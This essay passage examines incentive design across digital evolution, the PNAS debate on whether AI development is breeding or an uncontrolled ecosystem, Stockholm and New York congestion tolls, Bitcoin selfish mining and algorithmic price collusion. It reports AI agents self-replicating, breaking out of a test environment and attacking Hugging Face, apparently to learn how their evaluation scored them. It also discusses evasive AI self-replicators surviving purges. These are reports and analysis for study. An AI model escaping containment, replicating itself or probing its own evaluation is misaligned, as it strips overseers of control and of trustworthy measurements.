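Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions to a call for surprising results. The collection shows that such failures happen in many kinds of task, but not how often, since few people would have submitted a run in which the measure worked as planned. Lehman and colleagues think a mismatch between the measure and its purpose is probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers. They may well be right, but they based this on their experience as practitioners and did not count cases. The repairs were easier than they would be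 outside a laboratory, because the researchers could watch the creatures fall over, stop the program and start again.

### Whether people can keep control of what they breed

Researchers disagree about whether breeding is a good model for the future of AI. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will subject AI systems to natural selection and so favour selfish ones. He relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, differences in reproductive success, and inheritance. AI systems can meet all three if companies keep and copy the more successful designs. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on Hendrycks's paper, defines selfish traits as those that expand AI systems' influence at the expense of humans. A system could be selfish in this sense, whatever its motives, if it helped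 people build more intelligent successors that are harder to understand.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that AI systems must therefore become selfish. They argue that evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Wild organisms change mostly through small, undirected variations that pass from parent to offspring, whereas AI developers foresee some of the effects of their changes, borrow ideas from competitors and sometimes redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich therefore compare AI systems to domesticated animals. People decide which systems to copy and can select for obedience, as breeders have done with dogs.

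Muir's hens support part of this reply. Intense selection made them safer to live with, so competition alone does not imply selfishness. But the quail experiment shows that human control is not enough to prevent harm. People chose which quail would breed, and although nobody wanted more of them to die, mortality rose in the line selected only on direct effects. Domestication protects people only from harms that the breeder's criterion includes, or that happen to decline along with something it includes.

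Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry renewed the warning in a paper on "evolvable AI", published in PNAS in April 2026. Their abstract, reproduced in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, where humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. They fear that AI could move from the first to the second, and that even breeding may go wrong.

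Their main objection to the analogy with domestic animals is that people select AI systems for a different kind of trait. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, explains that farmers have bred animals for traits that don't affect how easily people can control them, such as better wool in sheep. Developers, however, select AI systems for cognitive ability, which could help a system deceive people or escape.

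In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, a reply on his blog, Boudry answers that chess programs far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control. This is weak evidence about AI agents, because a chess program can only choose moves on a board. An agent that people select for writing software and operating computers acquires skills that it could use to evade control. Boudry's more general point, that ability does not bring a desire for dominance, is still a valid objection to treating the two as the same trait. In terms of the rule for traits that move together, the dispute is about the covariance between capability and resistance to control, which neither side has measured.

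The two sides also disagree about who counts as a breeder. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry note that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public. Even if its developer selects for docility, social media platforms may select for engagement and criminals for the ability to attack computers. Boudry replies that many breeders with different aims are still breeders, just as thousands of farmers shaped medieval crops without a central plan. He argues that diverse aims make it less likely that all AI systems will evolve in one dangerous direction. He accepts that people may breed harmful systems, but attributes the harm to their intentions, as with cigarettes that companies design to be addictive.

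### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry condensed his argument into a letter to PNAS, and Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, they argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare catastrophic failures hard to find. For example, a system that fails disastrously in one task out of a million has a 99% chance of passing 10,000 tests without a failure. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry largely concedes the point, but adds that breeders judged animals by their outward traits for thousands of years without understanding genetics. However, breeders could tolerate an occasional vicious dog, while Müller and colleagues are concerned with failures that would be unacceptable even once.

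It is harder to settle how close AI is to an ecosystem scenario. The original paper cites the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system that keeps an archive of coding agents, has a language model rewrite them, and tests the new versions. Boudry objects that success on coding tests chosen by people largely determines which agents produce offspring, so the system still counts as selective breeding. In their reply, Müller and colleagues point to experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers to do so. They acknowledge that these abilities did not evolve, but argue that the abilities make an ecosystem scenario possible.

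A reader of Boudry's post brought up the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated test environment. The attack is strong evidence that agents can escape containment, but it is not evidence of Darwinian evolution, which would also require copies to inherit, over many generations, differences that affect how well they spread.

*Getting Back to Nature*, a review of domestic species that return to the wild, notes that many have done so even though domestication had made them less suited to life there. Boudry expects self-replicating AI systems to get loose eventually, by accident or through malice. He also accepts the warning of Müller, Steels and Szathmáry that imperfect attempts to eliminate such systems would favour those hardest to eliminate.

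Suppose each purge removes 99% of ordinary copies but only half of an evasive type, which starts at one in 10,000. If both types multiply at the same rate between purges, the evasive type makes up 0.5% of the population after one purge, 20% after two and 93% after three. Ofria's organisms evolved to pass his test under the same kind of pressure.

Boudry thinks the likely result is a long arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and he expects well-behaved AI systems to help with the defence. He notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He mentions an awkward exception, the large animals that prehistoric humans drove to extinction, but argues that those animals had no intelligent allies and people would have them. The team behind the original paper takes a much darker view, according to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. They argue that an efficient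 self-replicator would eventually divert resources that people need to survive, and they want reproduction to remain under complete, centralised human control.

Despite these disagreements, the two sides agree on much. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry writes that "everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction", and the distinction between breeders and ecosystems rests on the same two conditions. Both sides consider uncontrolled evolution of AI dangerous, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents, but they differ on how urgent the danger is. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against grave harm. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm, for example when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of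 fossil fuels.

The two scenarios may also be hard to tell apart. In Harris's model, for instance, people decide how much computing power each program's descendants receive, but the programs design the descendants. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators cannot use the distinction until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing the "evolvability" of the whole system around a model, since a model that cannot evolve by itself may be part of a system that can.

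## Observation of incentive systems in use

The effect of an incentive is harder to isolate in a system that people actually use than in an experiment or simulation. Researchers who breed hens or simulate markets can repeat a run under different rules, but a city introduces a road toll only once, and its drivers also respond to fuel prices, roadworks and the weather. The advantage of observing systems in use is that the participants have their own time and money at stake, and no experimenter recruited them.

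### Stockholm's on-and-off toll

On 3 January 2006, Stockholm began charging drivers who crossed a ring of control points around the inner city. *The Stockholm congestion charges – five years on* reports that each weekday crossing cost €2 at the busiest times, €1.50 in the half hours before and after, and €1 during the rest of the day, up to €6 a day. Drivers could pay, travel at another time, take public transport or stay at home.

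Stockholm's congestion charge was meant to reduce traffic across the cordon by 10–15%, a target that *The Stockholm congestion charging system* describes as loosely based on earlier studies. *The Stockholm Congestion-Charging Trial 2006* (Eliasson, Hultkrantz and colleagues, 2009) found that traffic during charging hours settled at about 22% below the previous year's level after the first month.

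A comparison with the previous year cannot rule out other causes, such as a change in fuel prices. But the trial ended on 31 July, and Jonas Eliasson told TransportXtra, in *Introducing road user charging need not be political suicide*, that traffic then "almost rebounded" to its earlier level. The city brought the charge back in August 2007, and *The Stockholm congestion charges* (Eliasson, 2014) again puts the reduction at around 20%. To explain these changes, another cause would have had to begin and end on roughly the same dates as the charge.

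The rebound also fits the theory of the two-road toll, in which drivers return to the crowded road once the toll is gone. The rebound was not quite complete, so some people may have kept new habits, but the city could not have stopped charging after seven months and relied on habit to keep traffic down.

After the trial, drivers could also vote in a referendum on whether to keep the charge, and a majority of voters supported it. Eliasson and colleagues attribute this result to a radical change in public attitudes during the trial, as people could see for themselves that travel times were shorter. According to *Swedish congestion charges*, the reduction in traffic grew over the first five years.

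### New York's toll and its moving comparisons

Since 5 January 2025, New York has charged vehicles that enter Manhattan at or below 60th Street. The once-daily charge for a car is $9 between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m. on weekdays and between 9 a.m. and 9 p.m. at weekends, and $2.25 at other times. The charge for trucks is higher. Taxi passengers instead pay $0.75 per trip, and Uber and Lyft passengers pay $1.50. Two riverside highways are exempt.

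Estimates of the toll's effect vary widely, mainly because researchers compare traffic with different baselines. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which collects the toll and spends the revenue on public transport, had to estimate how many vehicles would have entered without it. According to the MTA's *Congestion Relief Zone Tolling First Evaluation Report* (2026), regional planners count entries on one Wednesday each October, and they counted about 640,000 in both 2022 and 2023. The MTA used bridge and tunnel traffic to adjust this number for weekends and seasons, then compared the result with the entries its cameras recorded in 2025.

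*The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) used Google Maps data from other large US cities to estimate how fast New York's traffic would have moved without the congestion toll. *Cordon Tolls and Urban Traffic Volumes* (Prajapati, 2026) compared streets inside the toll zone with Manhattan streets north of it.

| Measure | Change | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
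| Vehicles entering, January–October 2025 (MTA) | −11% | Adjusted counts from 2022 and 2023 |
| Miles driven in the zone, January–September 2025 (MTA) | −7.1% | Same months of 2024 |
| Speed in the zone and on the free highways, January–October 2025 (MTA) | +4.6% | Same months of 2024 |
| Speed in the zone (Cook and colleagues) | +11% | Estimate from other cities |
| Vehicles on streets in the zone (Prajapati) | −42% | Streets north of the zone |

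The two speed estimates may both be right, because the MTA's figure is the change since the previous year, while Cook and colleagues estimate the toll's effect. If both covered the same roads and hours, they would imply that traffic would have slowed by about 6% without the toll. They cover slightly different roads and use speed data from different companies, so this reconciliation is only rough.

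The fall in miles driven is reported to a decimal place, but the estimate is not that precise. It is the average of two models from one data company, and the models' totals imply falls of about 4% and 10%.

Prajapati's estimate of 42% is hard to reconcile with the MTA's counts, possibly because drivers who avoid the zone use the comparison streets instead. Suppose two streets carry 100 cars each, and a toll on one moves 10 cars to the other. Traffic on the tolled street has fallen by 10%, but comparing its 90 cars with the other street's 110 shows a fall of 18%. Diversion would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. Prajapati's separate estimates for peak and off-peak hours are both smaller than the main estimate, which suggests that the result depends on how the calculation is set up.

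Prajapati found 25% more traffic on the East River bridges in the sample, which is consistent with drivers seeking free routes. Cook and colleagues found little evidence that diverted traffic slowed other roads. Speeds rose most, by an average of 6.4%, on the roads most used by drivers going to or from the zone. Even trips entirely outside the zone became 0.4–1.9% faster, depending on how close they were to it. Cook and colleagues estimate that these small gains account for most of the total benefit to drivers, because untolled trips vastly outnumber tolled ones.

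Traffic in the toll zone moved 15% faster in the first four months and about 10% faster afterwards. Cook and colleagues suggest that some drivers came back after learning that the roads were faster. The toll still discourages the rest, so the gain need not disappear the way it often does when a city widens a road and new traffic fills it.

### Charging for entry when the goal is less congestion

Congestion depends on how many vehicles are on the streets, when, and how far they drive. New York charges most vehicles for entering its congestion zone, which is only a proxy for how much they add to congestion. Once drivers have paid, they can drive around the zone all day at no extra charge.

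Drivers have responded to the timing of the higher rate. On weekdays, the only hour with more entries than before was 4 to 5 a.m., just before that rate begins. The MTA found this shift among private vehicles but not among trucks or taxis. The shift is probably useful, because the streets have room to spare at that hour. But New York charges the same $9 at 10 a.m. as at 5 p.m. A price that varied with traffic, like Sandholm's toll, would also give drivers a reason to avoid the most congested part of the day.

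The mix of vehicles has changed too. Taxis and other hired cars made up 27.5% of weekday entries in the MTA's count from 2023 and 33.8% between January and October 2025. The earlier count may have missed some of them, so the true increase could be smaller. A passenger pays much less extra for a hired car than for driving in, although both take up the same space. But at $0.75 a trip, the charges on a busy taxi also reach $9 after 12 trips.

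SparkyData's *Twenty months of the toll* (2026), an independent analysis of public records, shows the trend continuing. From March to mid-September 2026, weekday entries were 3.4% lower than a year earlier. Entries by cars, pickups and vans fell by 7%, while those by taxis and hired cars rose by 2%. Because the same cameras counted entries in both years, the comparison does not need a model of traffic without the toll, but it also cannot show how much of the change the toll caused.

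SparkyData reports that the city's measure of yellow-taxi speeds has fallen to 6.5 mph, the lowest in its public records. The number of vehicles entering this part of Manhattan has dropped by about a quarter since the late 1990s, yet taxis became slower during the 2010s. Speed also depends on construction, double parking and how far each vehicle drives, so fewer entries don't guarantee faster traffic. The fall in taxi speeds is consistent with Cook and colleagues' findings, because traffic can slow down and still be faster than it would have been without a toll.

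The evidence for less traffic is much stronger than the evidence for cleaner air, but official publicity can make the air-quality evidence look more settled than it is. The MTA's anniversary press release, *ICYMI: Less Traffic, Better Transit* (2026), cites a Cornell University study that found a 22% drop in fine-particle pollution inside the zone. However, the MTA's own evaluation found no significant change in fine particles around the region, and Cook and colleagues found no detectable effect in the zone.

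### Bitcoin pays for blocks

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central bookkeeper. Computers called miners compete to add each block of new transactions to its record, the blockchain, by solving a puzzle through trial and error. The winner receives newly created bitcoins and the fees users offered for their transactions.

Bitcoin's protocol, the set of rules its software follows, pays miners only for blocks that end up in the longest chain. Anyone can mine, anywhere and with any machine. A miner with 10% of the computing power should find about 10% of the blocks, so the reward appears to be proportional to the work. The payment rule also seems to give miners a reason to announce each block immediately, before another miner's block takes its place.

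Eyal and Sirer (2013), in *Majority is not Enough*, showed that a large group of miners, called a pool, can do better by waiting. They called the strategy selfish mining. The pool keeps a new block secret and starts work on the next one, while everyone else is still trying to extend the old chain. What happens next depends on who finds a block first:

- If the pool does, it is two blocks ahead. When the others come within one block of it, the pool publishes its longer chain, and they lose the reward for their work.
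- If the others do, the pool immediately publishes its secret block. Two chains of equal length now compete, and the next block decides which survives.

The pool wastes some of its own work, but it can waste more of everyone else's. Let g be the fraction of the other miners' computing power that works on the pool's chain when there is a tie. In Eyal and Sirer's model, the pool gets more than its proportional share of the rewards if its share of the computing power is above

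(1 − g)/(3 − 2g).

If nobody else supports the pool's chain in a tie (g = 0), the threshold is a third. Miners normally work on whichever block reaches them first, so a pool with very fast connections could push g towards 1 and the threshold towards zero. Eyal and Sirer proposed that miners choose between tied chains at random, which makes g a half and raises the threshold to a quarter. Even at its highest, the threshold is well below a half, so an honest majority is not enough to make honest mining the most profitable strategy.

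### When selfish mining would pay

Suppose a pool has 40% of the computing power and loses every tie that it does not break itself. If miners find 1,000 blocks, about 705 end up in the chain under this model, and the pool owns about 341 of them. It would have earned 400 by mining honestly, so at first the attack costs it money.

The attack becomes profitable only after Bitcoin adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle, which it does every 2,016 blocks to keep the average time between blocks near ten minutes. The wasted work slows the chain, so the adjustment makes the puzzle easier. The chain then grows as fast as it would under honest mining, and the pool owns about 484 of every 1,000 blocks added.

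The strategy can be profitable in the model, but that is not evidence that miners use it. An attack would leave discarded blocks and bursts of blocks published together, but discarded blocks also occur by accident when two miners find blocks at nearly the same time. A pool may also hesitate to attack because its bitcoins and machines would lose value if users stopped trusting the currency. The model leaves out this deterrent because it counts only the pool's share of the rewards.

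If someone did attack, the attack could strengthen itself. *On the Preliminary Investigation of Selfish Mining Strategy with Multiple Selfish Miners* (2018) points out that honest miners would earn less and might stop mining or join the selfish pool, either of which would increase the pool's share.

### Pools and electricity

Bitcoin's rewards encourage miners to form pools even without an attack. A miner with one hundred-thousandth of the total computing power would find a block about once every two years. A pool divides its rewards among its members, which gives each a small but steady income. In June 2014 a single pool, GHash.IO, briefly passed half of Bitcoin's computing power. Such concentration conflicts with the goal of a currency without a central authority, but the payment for a block is the same however concentrated mining becomes.

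Pool shares can overstate or understate how concentrated control of mining is. Members can leave a pool, so its operator does not control their machines as an owner would. One owner could also divide machines among several pools and appear to be many small miners.

The rewards also drive electricity use. Suppose the day's blocks are worth $100 in total and each machine costs $4 a day to run. With ten machines, each earns $10, so buying another is attractive. But the puzzle gets harder as machines are added, so the number of blocks stays the same and a new machine only takes rewards from the others, which is an externality. Miners keep adding machines until there are 25, each earning just its cost of $4. If the price of bitcoin doubles, they can run 50 before the profit disappears.

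The extra machines add some security, because an attacker needs more of them to outpace everyone else. But nothing in the protocol compares this benefit with the cost of the electricity. Estimates of Bitcoin's consumption in recent years commonly exceed 100 terawatt-hours a year, roughly as much as the Netherlands uses. The exact figure is unknown because nobody has a complete list of the machines or knows how efficient each one is.

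### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Bitcoin's miners compete for a fixed prize, but sellers can do better by competing less, and software may learn this without anyone intending it. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Each program's reward was its own seller's profit. The programs could see past prices but could not communicate, and they had no instructions about cooperation.

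The pricing programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price. To find out why, the researchers forced one program to undercut its rival. The rival cut its price in response, and then both gradually returned to high prices. This punishment makes undercutting unprofitable. Suppose each seller earns 10 per round at the high price. A seller that undercuts earns 14 in the first round, then 4 and 7 while prices recover, for a total of 25 instead of the 30 it would have earned by keeping its price high.

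The same forced undercutting showed that many of the language-model agents described earlier were following fixed rules. The Q-learners' high prices did depend on a threat, but the learners needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice in a stable market. A shop that let an untrained program experiment for that long would lose a lot of money, and its rivals, costs and customers would change in the meantime.

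### German petrol stations

It is hard to find out whether real markets behave this way, because sellers rarely announce that software sets their prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had detailed price records but no list of which stations used the software.

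They therefore looked for sudden, lasting changes in how each station set prices, such as how often it changed them and how quickly it reacted to a rival. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available, which supports the method. Some stations may still be in the wrong group, because a new manager could also change how a station sets its prices.

A second difficulty is that stations choose whether to adopt the software. If they adopted it when local business was improving, their margins (the difference between price and cost) would have risen anyway. Assad and colleagues dealt with this by using brand-level adoption as an instrumental variable. A brand's headquarters can make the software available to all its stations, and this decision should have little to do with local conditions at any one station. The approach works only if the brand's decision affects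 a station's margin through the software alone. A brand that introduced the software along with a new pricing strategy would violate this condition.

The table shows the estimates in the 2020 working-paper version by Assad and colleagues.

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |
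| All markets with competitors | +9% on average |

Margins rose only at stations with local competitors, and in markets with two stations only when both adopted the software. This suggests that the software weakened competition, because better demand prediction alone should also have helped stations without local competitors.

A 28% higher margin raises the pump price by much less than 28%. If a station keeps 8 cents from a litre that sells for €1.40, its margin rises by about 2.2 cents, or 1.6% of the price. Over many litres, this could still cost customers a lot.

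The field study is consistent with the simulations, but it does not prove that the same mechanism was at work. Assad and colleagues observed prices, not the programs that set them. The programs may have learned to punish price cuts, or they may have followed simple rules that happened to soften competition. Higher margins also do not show that any company made an illegal agreement. This matters to regulators because a ban on agreements would do little if each station can buy its software independently and prices rise anyway.

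### Missing controls, hidden failures and changing rules

Nobody assigned the incentive at random in any of these cases. *Public transit gains and spatially uneven travel demand changes* (2026) notes that New York has no obvious control group, since the toll can affect travel throughout the region. Other cities are unaffected by the toll but differ in weather, economy and roadworks. Stockholm's reversal and the German stations without rivals are useful comparisons because an alternative explanation would have to fit them too.

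Observational studies also tend to cover systems that keep good records. Researchers could study pricing software at German petrol stations because the prices are public, but nobody could measure the effect of similar software if sellers used it in private negotiations. Designers may also never notice some successful exploits of their systems, so the known cases cannot show how often incentives fail.

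One well-documented failure already involves AI agents. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents under evaluation joined the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, apparently to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

Designers also change their rules while people are adapting to them. New York planned to start charging a $15 toll in June 2024, but the governor halted the plan that month and revived it in November at $9. The federal government then tried to end the toll, and a court order in May 2025 kept it in place. A commuter who expected the toll to disappear had little reason to sell a car or move house, so the first-year response may be smaller than the response to a toll that everyone expects to last.

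A rule change can be informative if measurements continue. The toll is due to rise to $12 in 2028, which could show how much further traffic responds to a higher price. However, the MTA built its baseline from counts in 2022 and 2023, which will be at least five years old by then. Traffic in the months just before the increase would be a better comparison.
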